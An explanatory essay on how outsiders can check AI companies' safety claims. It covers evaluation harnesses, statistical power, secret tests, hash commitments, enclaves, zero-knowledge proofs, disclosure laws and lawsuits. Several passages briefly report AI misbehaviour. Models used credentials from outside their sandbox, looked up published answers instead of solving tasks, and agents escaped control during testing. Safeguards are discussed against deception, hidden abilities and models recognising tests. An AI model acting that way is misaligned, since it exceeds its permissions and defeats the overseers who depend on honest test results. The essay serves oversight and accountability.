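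Faulty harnesses are a concern in safety testing because they usually make a model look less capable. In Liu and Han's experiment, one model lost 8 to 9 points in a harness that didn't let it continue answers that had run over the length limit. A similar loss in a test of whether a model can help build a weapon would make the model look safer than it is. A journalist who reads that a model failed a dangerous task can ask how many of the failures were due to cut-off answers or broken tools.

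### What an open harness lets people do

The UK AI Security Institute offers its own harness, Inspect, for free. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes its three parts: a task, which holds the questions and correct answers; a solver, the system that tries to answer them; and a scorer, which marks the results. Other open harnesses include OpenCompass, Stanford's HELM and one from EleutherAI, and testers sometimes combine them.

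Inspect also comes with a public library of ready-made evaluations. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains how volunteers add to it. They get five weeks and a written plan, and work in pairs to check each other's code. People then read the logs, the records of what the model did, to confirm that a leading model or a human could complete the tasks. This catches broken tools, as well as models that pass by using a trick.

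A non-expert can read an evaluation's logs without knowing how to program. A log shows what the model received, what it did and what score it got, so a reader can notice, for example, that a model got a zero because a web page wouldn't load. But running an evaluation requires a paid account with the model's developer and someone comfortable with Python. This is a small job for a programmer if the test is already in the library, and a much larger one if the test is new, judging by the volunteers' five weeks.

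The computing can be cheap enough for a local newspaper to afford. Sánchez asked six leading models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. A full set of answers from one model cost between $6 and $99, or roughly 5 to 81 cents an answer, depending on the model and on how many irrelevant documents it had to search.

Finding a mismatch between two scores is easier than explaining it. Google once reported that a Gemini model had scored 71.8% on MMLU, but outside researchers got 65.22%. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to recreate them. So nobody could tell from the two scores whether Google's was too high or the outsiders had used worse prompts. A company that publishes its test settings, including its prompts, helps its critics and also protects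 itself from unfair accusations.

Open tools also can't make a company act on their results. The British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Inspect would survive such changes because it is public. But the paper describes tools as only a partial protection when nobody has the authority to act on the results.

### Small differences need enormous tests

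Suppose an outsider with full access wants to check whether Mythos 5.2 really uses credentials or files from outside its sandbox less often than Opus 5.5, given rates of 3.1% and 3.3%. The number of scenarios needed depends on the average of the two rates and the difference between them.

If each model faces *n* scenarios, chance alone typically moves the measured difference by about

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

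This is the standard error. By the usual 5% standard of significance, a difference counts only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. Measured differences vary around the true one, so to have an 80% chance of passing that bar, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

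If *p* is 0.032 and *d* is 0.002, *n* is about 124,000 scenarios for each model. About 60,000 would be enough to make a measured gap of this size just significant, but a tester using that many would detect a true gap of this size only about half the time. At Sánchez's prices, 124,000 answers would cost between $5,700 and $100,000 per model, and sandbox scenarios may cost more than questions about documents.

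A rerun with 1,000 scenarios each would be affordable but too small to test Anthropic's claim. Even if the published rates were exactly right, Mythos 5.2 would come out worse in nearly 40% of such reruns. Either result could easily be due to chance, so a critic shouldn't take one as proof that Anthropic was wrong, nor a supporter take the other as confirmation.

Larger differences take far fewer tasks to detect. By Liu and Han's figures, a test with 445 tasks detects a gap of about 5 points 80% of the time, while one with 45 tasks detects a 12-point gap only about half the time. Before paying for a rerun, an editor could ask for the smallest difference it could reliably detect.

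### AI agents as checkers

An agent could do much of the programmer's work. A benchmark called CORE-Bench tests agents on a similar task, reproducing published research from its code and data. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The hard version of CORE-Bench scored 0.852, compared with 0.151 for a web browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very uncertain. A consistent ranking helps someone choose an agent, but even the best agent may not be reliable.

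Sánchez's experiment gives some idea of how often agents get facts wrong. The six models answered 83% to 89% of questions correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 67.5% to 80.5% when irrelevant documents were added. The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Sánchez also describes a case from real use where Claude Fable 5 combined accurate numbers with made-up explanations. This is only one case, but it is worrying because a reader who checks the numbers may then believe the explanations too.

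Rerunning an evaluation differs from searching documents, so these error rates may not carry over. Agents might also look up a company's published score instead of measuring it, just as models looked up the published solution to a coding task. Cutting off the agent's web access and not telling it the reported score would be sensible precautions.

Sánchez recommends requiring a "receipt" for every statement, a link to the specific evidence behind it. A non-expert can pick a few statements at random and follow their links. For a rerun, the receipt would be the log of the attempt the agent describes.

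Another problem arises if the agent comes from the company under examination, for example if a reporter asks Claude to rerun one of Anthropic's evaluations, or if the harness uses Claude to score the answers. Even if Claude doesn't favor Anthropic, it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. This could have happened when Anthropic used Claude to search for misconduct in Claude's own records.

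Using a rival's model reduces that risk, but the rival may gain from a bad result. It would be better to use models from two or three companies and look closely at the cases where they disagree. Models that agree may still be wrong, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions. In Sánchez's experiment, almost every model got the simplest questions right, and all six did worse on those that required four or five linked look-ups.

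So a person should still check a sample. If someone reads 100 of the scorer's verdicts, picked at random, and finds no mistakes, the 3/*n* rule puts the scorer's error rate below about 3%. Many safety evaluations depend on whether an answer was harmful or the model refused a request. An ordinary reader can often judge this, though not when the subject is weapons chemistry.

### Public tests and secret tests

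Outsiders can rerun a test only if they have it, but once a test is public, developers can train on it, by accident or on purpose. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why Hugging Face replaced the tests in its ranking after a year. Models had reached human performance on some of them, and a few newer models showed signs of having trained on the questions or very similar ones, so their scores no longer indicated how well they would do on anything else.

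Keeping the test secret prevents this, but then everyone else has to trust the tester's report of the result. Anthropic's CoBench, which consists of the company's own engineering problems, is an extreme case because Anthropic both owns the test and makes the models being tested.

A tester can publish some tasks and keep similar ones back, as METR does. A model that does much better on the public tasks may have been trained on them, or those tasks may happen to suit it. Outsiders can also write new questions of the same kind after a model's release, too late for the developer to have trained it on them. A teacher or a nurse could write good questions for simple tests, such as whether a chatbot refers a distressed teenager to a helpline.

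Another problem is that web pages change, so tests that use the live internet can be hard to repeat. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents in one evaluation so that people could repeat it.

### When a test is too dangerous to publish

A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may contain instructions for building one. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that such material should stay secret, but they don't think secrecy should be free. They propose that NeurIPS, one of the main conferences on machine learning, sort the safety claims in the papers it receives into three tiers:

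| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Everything needed to rerun the test | A normal scientific conclusion |
| 2: Controlled | Publication is risky, but confidential review is possible | Full material for a private panel and a summary for everyone else | A strong conclusion, with qualifications |
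| 3: Restricted | Even confidential review isn't possible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only |

The central rule, given in the last column, is that anyone who withholds the evidence for a claim must claim less. A company that shows its weapons tests to nobody could still report that it ran them, but it couldn't use them to conclude that its model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

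Authors would also have to state the scope of each claim, including the model version tested, the safeguards that were on, and whether the test took place in real use or in a laboratory. Reviewers could challenge the choice of tier, since a company might ask for secrecy just to avoid the work of publishing.

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the second tier with an invented paper, which claims on the basis of 2,400 secret prompts that a model gives too little help with weapons to cross a threshold. The panel sees the prompts, the scoring rules and the model, and publishes a short statement that the evidence is adequate, with three reservations: the AI judge disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample, the testers gave the model no tools, and nobody examined whether the model recognized that it was being tested. A legislator could understand these reservations without seeing the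 prompts, and could work out that an 8% error rate would affect about 190 of the 2,400 verdicts.

The paper answers five objections. The first is that dangerous material can't be released. The paper replies that the second tier doesn't require release. Medical ethics boards already review private patient data in confidence. Another objection is that test results don't carry over to real use. The paper replies that a scope statement at least makes this gap visible, which is a fair answer, though it doesn't narrow the gap.

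Another objection is that reviewers might leak secrets or be too close to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude anyone who had written a paper with the authors in the past five years and log all access to the material. They admit that few people are qualified and many of those have ties to the companies.

The two remaining objections are more serious. Companies don't need a conference's approval to publish safety claims, and stricter rules might lead them to submit fewer papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review, and that regulators give more weight to reviewed work. That may be true of research papers, but the claims that accompany a new model usually appear in a system card on the company's own website, without conference review. The confidential panel would also start with at most five papers per conference, each requiring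 40 to 60 hours of work.

The rule about shrinking claims doesn't depend on NeurIPS. Instead of "tests found no danger," a newspaper could write "the company says its tests found no danger, but nobody outside the company has seen them."

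## Disclosures that can be proved true or punished if false

When nobody outside a company has seen its safety tests, readers have more reason to believe what it publishes about them if the company made commitments before it knew the results, if software can prove part of the claim, or if someone is likely to punish a lie. Medicine has the longest experience with commitments made in advance.

### Registering a trial before it starts

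If a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, it has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect by luck (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the researchers publish only that outcome, their paper will mislead readers even if every number in it is correct.

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers who want to publish a trial to register it in a public database before the first patient joins. The entry names the primary outcome, the main thing the trial will measure, such as deaths within a year. The database also keeps a dated record of later changes. Anyone can compare the published paper with the entry.

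In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, such as the standard care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registration works only if someone compares the published paper with what was registered. The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by the doctor Ben Goldacre, did this for every trial that five top medical journals published over about six weeks in late 2015. The team checked whether each paper reported the outcomes listed in the plan or register entry from before the trial, and whether the researchers had added others. Researchers may change their outcomes, but they are supposed to say so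 in the paper. If they hadn't, the team wrote to the journal.

Of the 67 trials, 58 needed a letter. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the promised primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of about five outcomes each without saying they were new. The five journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Two of them, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, published none. Editors at another journal replied that register entries can be vague or out of date, which is a fair objection to some of the individual findings.

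Medical students did much of the checking for COMPare, which took more patience than expertise. They found the discrepancies fairly easily but couldn't make the five journals correct them, even though all five had endorsed the reporting rules.

An AI company could register an evaluation in the same way. The entry would name the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, and the score at which the company would call the model dangerous. Anthropic has stated such a score for CoBench, its internal engineering test, but not for the biology tests of Mythos 5.2.

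### Committing to a plan without revealing it

A company may have good reasons not to publish its test plan, since the plan could contain dangerous questions. It can still prove later that it didn't change the plan, by publishing a hash of it in advance. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while the smallest change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 64 characters, of which the first 16 are enough to show the effect of one capital letter:

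| Text | Start of its SHA-256 fingerprint |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

Nobody has publicly shown two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to work backward from a fingerprint to an unknown file. A company could use these properties as follows:

1. It writes its plan in a file: "500 tasks, three attempts each. We will call the model dangerous if it completes more than 25."
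2. It adds a long random string to the file. Without one, an outsider who guessed the wording could try every number from 0 to 500 and see which gave the right fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere it can't alter, such as a newspaper or a public log.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It publishes the file, including the random string. Anyone can run SHA-256 on the file and compare the result with the old fingerprint.

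If the company had changed 25 to 40 after seeing the results, the fingerprints wouldn't match. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the company can show the file to a regulator, who can make the same comparison.

Scientists used a cruder form of commitment centuries ago. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler an anagram of a Latin sentence to prove that he had discovered something about Saturn without revealing the discovery. Kepler unscrambled it into a different sentence, about moons of Mars. Hashes are better than anagrams because a good commitment has only one solution.

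A company could still cheat by committing to many plans and revealing only the one that its model passed. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing each of ten independent plans, it has an 89% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A reader should ask how many fingerprints the company published and whether it has opened all of them. The company could also run the tests in secret before it commits to anything. A medical register has the same weakness, but a trial is harder to hide than a run of a computer program because it involves patients and hospitals.

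### Who checks whether companies keep their promises

AI companies have made public commitments in their safety frameworks, and a few groups check these commitments roughly as COMPare checked trials. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, records policy changes and apparent violations on its website, Watchtower. Gallagher describes several of these cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

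In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Readers can judge that explanation without knowing how MASK works, by checking whether the original promise made an exception for coding models.

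Google had promised new evaluations for any update with a "material increase in performance." In February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson first said the old ones applied and later said Google had run additional ones. Outsiders could see that the score had risen, but their only evidence of the additional evaluations was Google's statement.

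The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI that month also raised a legal question, because California's SB 53 had required large AI companies since January to follow their own published frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

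OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company conceded it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

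OpenAI explained its reading of the rule in the safety report released with the model, and COMPare accepted changes that researchers declared. But a clarification is less convincing when it comes after the model has reached the threshold. Several outside readers, including Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the original wording was clear. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

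Firm promises can also make a company's tests less reliable. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, and dropped that promise in February 2026. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Still, a company that must stop if its model crosses a threshold has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it, so a strict promise makes it more important that someone else can confirm the test results.

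### Evaluations inside secure hardware

A company that fixes its plan in advance could still misreport the result, but special hardware can prevent this. Some processors can run a program inside an enclave, a sealed-off area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the enclave is running.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to solve a problem of mutual distrust, in which the developer won't hand over its model and the auditor won't hand over its questions. Their system works like this:

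1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. An enclave starts up and creates a digital lock that only it can open. The hardware signs a statement naming the enclave's program and the lock.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer locks the model, the auditor locks the test, and both send them to the enclave.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
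5. The hardware signs a second statement, which ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

Neither side sees the other's secrets, and neither can change the score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version outside the enclave. An attested score can therefore be accurate for the compressed model but too low for the one people use.

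The enclave was also slow, because it ran on an ordinary processor and not on the graphics chips that usually run AI models:

| | Enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times, but that figure covers only the move from a graphics chip to an ordinary processor. The enclave roughly doubled the cost again, so the total by their prices is about 48 times. A test with 2,400 prompts and 500-token answers would take seven and a half days on one processor with an enclave and cost about $70, compared with less than two hours and $1.50 on a graphics chip. They expect enclaves on graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times. But leading models are far larger than Llama-3.1-8B and need many chips at once, which those enclaves didn't support in 2025.

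An attestation is only as reliable as the hardware and the company that makes it. Amazon made the hardware in this experiment and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so a skeptic might not trust Amazon's signature on a test of Claude. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. A developer can repeat the test on hardware from several manufacturers so that readers can choose which signature to trust, but this gives thieves more chances to steal the model.

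### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the hardware manufacturer's signature. It lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why.

A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is color-blind, that the two balls differ. Bob holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same color, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. Her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (0.5²⁰). If she does give 20 correct answers in a row, Bob knows that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

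*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, published in 2024 by Tobin South and colleagues, describes how a developer can prove its model's score on an evaluation while keeping the model secret. The method uses zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without questioning the person who made them. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its model, runs the model on public test questions, and produces proofs that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers. It then combines the proofs into a certificate of the overall score.

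South and colleagues demonstrated this on very small models, because creating a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own. Later in 2024, another team used a system called zkLLM to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training.) At 15 minutes a run, 2,400 runs would take 25 days on one machine.

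### What the proof covers

Both methods prove only that this program, given these questions, produced this score from a model with this fingerprint. That rules out a made-up score or a score from a different model, but it doesn't settle several other questions.

Even if a score is proved correct, the test may be a bad one. If none of the questions is about weapons, the score doesn't show whether the model helps people build them. The model may also have recognized the test, which an enclave doesn't prevent. And the company may have tested 20 versions of the model and published only the best score, unless it had committed in advance to publish every score.

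Customers may also be using a different model from the one evaluated, or the same model with weaker filters. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the company could also run its public service in enclaves, which would load only models whose fingerprints are in the log and attach a signed statement to every answer. A customer who gets a harmful answer could then prove to a regulator which model gave it and what score that model had received. This would be much stronger evidence to show others than a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. But the company would have to pay the extra cost on every conversation, not just on one evaluation.

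Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that rival countries should build this kind of verification system before they trust each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with arms control. Dong also hopes that mathematical proof can sometimes settle whether code written by a model matches the model's description of it. That is realistic for a small program with an exact specification, but no one has an exact specification of "harmless." Dong accepts that countries would still argue about where to set limits, and that a single certificate isn't enough when models change so often. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifiable audits among the field's unsolved problems.

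### Letting software do the checking

Few people could check a digital signature by hand, but web browsers do it for them. When someone visits their bank's website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that it belongs to the bank. The browser checks the signature and shows a warning if something is wrong. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and for years the public had no way to know whether an authority had issued a false one.

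In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Someone used them to spy on people in Iran. The fraud was discovered after an Iranian user saw a warning in the Chrome browser and asked about it on a Google help forum. Chrome contained a list of the certificates that Google really used, so it could detect false ones for Google's sites, but it had no such list for most other sites.

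Google engineers designed a system called Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to public logs and gets back a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has shown a warning for new certificates that come without receipts. The logs link their entries with hashes, so anyone who watches a log can tell if its operator removes or changes an old entry. Website owners can search the logs for their domain names to find certificates they never requested.

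In 2015 Google found through the logs that Symantec, then one of the biggest certificate authorities, had issued certificates for Google's sites without permission. Symantec said at first that its staff had issued a small number for testing. Google found more in the logs, and within weeks Symantec had raised its own count into the thousands. In 2017, after further problems, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

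The public gets most of this protection without doing anything. Browsers do the routine checks, a few specialists watch the logs, and browser makers can impose a penalty that puts a certificate authority out of business. Apple uses a similar design for some of its AI features. An iPhone sends a request to Apple's AI servers only if the servers can prove that their software is listed in a public log, which researchers can inspect. Any chatbot app could run a similar check and show a warning if its model had no attested evaluation.

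Certificate logs work partly because a bank has a strong reason to look for false certificates in its own name. Nobody has a comparable reason to check an AI company's test scores, so regulators, journalists or rival companies would have to monitor a log of AI evaluations. Such a log also wouldn't satisfy the German court that ruled on voting computers, because citizens would still depend on software they can't check, though they could at least choose between several checking programs from organizations that don't trust each other.

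### What disclosure laws require

Many safety claims can't be reduced to a score from a program. For these, the main safeguard against false statements is punishment. California, New York and the European Union all now have laws that require the largest AI developers to publish safety information, and each law punishes some kinds of falsehood:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
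|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Fines possible since August |
| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to deal with the risks |
| What officials get | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | Reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
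| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), this means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping the developer's control. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks or how the company manages them. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that honestly rates a risk as "low" and turns out to be wrong hasn't necessarily broken the law.

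New York's law lets the state's attorney general sue over false statements and missing reports. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

Meta declined to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the AI Act behind the code is binding, so a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements. The European Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request, though the public sees at most a summary of what the company tells officials.

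None of these laws guarantees that a disclosure is true, and a lie can be punished only after somebody discovers it. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The $1 million penalty is also small. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

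Companies can also choose how much they promise. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. Readers who want to know what California can enforce should therefore consult the legal framework rather than the better-known voluntary policy. A lie about the voluntary policy might still break the rule against misleading statements, but a failure to follow the policy would be harder to punish.

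### Lawsuits over safety statements

Ordinary consumer law may be a bigger threat to a company that lies. On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, each in its own courts. The states argue that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged suicide, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

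Arkansas is suing OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and a law on children's privacy. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. If a court counted 100,000 misled users as separate violations, the basic penalty alone could reach $1 billion. Arkansas also wants OpenAI to stop testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that the safeguards work.

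OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it was reviewing cases of misbehaving models and had found nothing close to the July break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This timing might affect what a court orders OpenAI to change, but it wouldn't excuse an earlier false statement.

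Florida had sued first, in June. Among other statements, it disputes an advertisement telling parents that "always-on teen safety protections" are built into ChatGPT, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. That claim is precise enough to test, since a single account without the protections would contradict "always-on." Florida also cites the European broadcasters' study of news answers, which journalists ran with free accounts, as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. In PPC Land's summary, the complaint makes the common mistake of treating all of the study's 45% as errors or misrepresentation, although much of that figure came from poor sourcing.

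California followed on November 16. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's public assurances that it monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The state is suing under California's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

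According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to the office that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure no outside test could have produced. The state had subpoenaed the company in September but complains that OpenAI mostly handed over public information, blog posts and redacted messages, so a legal demand doesn't guarantee a full answer.

These are still allegations, and many such cases end before a court decides who was right. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over harm to teenagers. Other companies will notice a sum that large, but a settlement usually doesn't establish which of a company's statements were false.

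### Anthropic's share offering

Investors have stronger rights than most users. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's amended S-1 of November 10, 2026, includes a safety disclosure. The company states that it has met its own threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it has observed in current models.

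Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, was false or incomplete about something a reasonable investor would probably have considered important. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. A person who knowingly lies in the statement can go to prison. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, which gives many people besides Anthropic's safety staff a reason to check the filing.

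Opinions get more legal protection than statements of fact. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still be misleading if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion. A statement by Anthropic that a risk is "low" would probably count as an opinion, and investors could then ask whether the company had concealed evidence against it.

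The threat of lawsuits encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, so a warning in an S-1 is weak evidence that the company is especially worried. A reassuring statement is more informative, because the company may have to pay if it's false. Anyone can read these filings for free on the SEC's website. A reporter could compare the S-1 with the latest system card on the same subject and ask Anthropic about any difference.

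Securities law protects investors, who may not be the people a product harms. Theranos, an American company, claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding the patients who had received unreliable results.

### Protection for people inside the company

Two young employees helped expose Theranos. Tyler Shultz wrote to a state regulator and talked to a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, and Erika Cheung wrote to federal inspectors. Both had worked with the company's machines and seen them fail, which investors and patients had not. Shultz's family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers to defend him against the company.

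An employee of an AI company may know that a published statement is false long before outsiders can find out. SB 53 forbids AI developers to silence or punish certain employees who reasonably believe that the company is endangering public safety or breaking the law, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and the largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to report problems internally. Employees who report securities fraud to the SEC can also receive 10% to 30% of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

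The California law protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists, so an employee who called a newspaper, as Shultz did, would have to rely on another law for protection.

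## Judging between experts without being one

When an AI company calls its model safe and a former employee disagrees, most people can't examine the evidence, so they have to decide whom to believe. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a non-expert can do this rationally. Recent experiments have measured how well people do it when the advisers are AI systems.

### Why relying on experts can be rational

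It's tempting to think that a rational person believes only what they have evidence for. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued against this:

1. An expert has studied a question and has good evidence for an answer.
2. A layperson can't follow the evidence, but has good reason to think that the expert has done the necessary work.
3. So the layperson has a good reason to believe the answer, even without any evidence of their own for it.
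4. If this didn't count as rational, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

Hardwig concludes that laypeople are sometimes more rational when they refuse to think for themselves. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

People can also rely on an expert who relies on another expert, but the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. A non-expert can ask who that is. In METR's review of Anthropic's August misalignment rating, the chain for the test results ends with people at Anthropic.

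Hardwig admits that when doctors disagree, the argument gives the patient no guidance except not to make their own diagnosis. The argument also assumes that people get better at answering a question by studying it for a long time. This is probably true when the question is whether a model can write malicious code, but it is less clear when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because there are no past cases to study.

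### A dispute among experts

People who know AI well disagree enormously about how dangerous it is:

| Who | Background | Stated view |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Runs Anthropic | 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (2025) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI in 2024 | 70% chance that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity (2024) |
| Yann LeCun | Professor at New York University, and Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 | The idea that AI threatens humanity is "complete B.S." (2024) |
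| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Computer scientists at Princeton University | Such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy (2024) |

The two percentages may not even describe the same event, since "really, really badly" could mean many things.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) lists five sources of evidence a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) turns similar ideas into checklists that she claims anyone with a high school education and web access can use.

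### Arguments

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true, but can see whether the expert answers objections. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point and the other never does, the first probably knows more. In Anderson's example, someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales. The denier then repeats the original statement, and even someone who knows no biology can see that this doesn't answer the paleontologist.

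Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor pass this test. In November 2025 they and several colleagues published a joint essay on what they agreed about, including that AI able to match people at nearly everything wouldn't be a normal technology if it arrived soon. A reader can see from the exchange that much of the dispute is about timing, which events will eventually settle, though the test doesn't show who is right.

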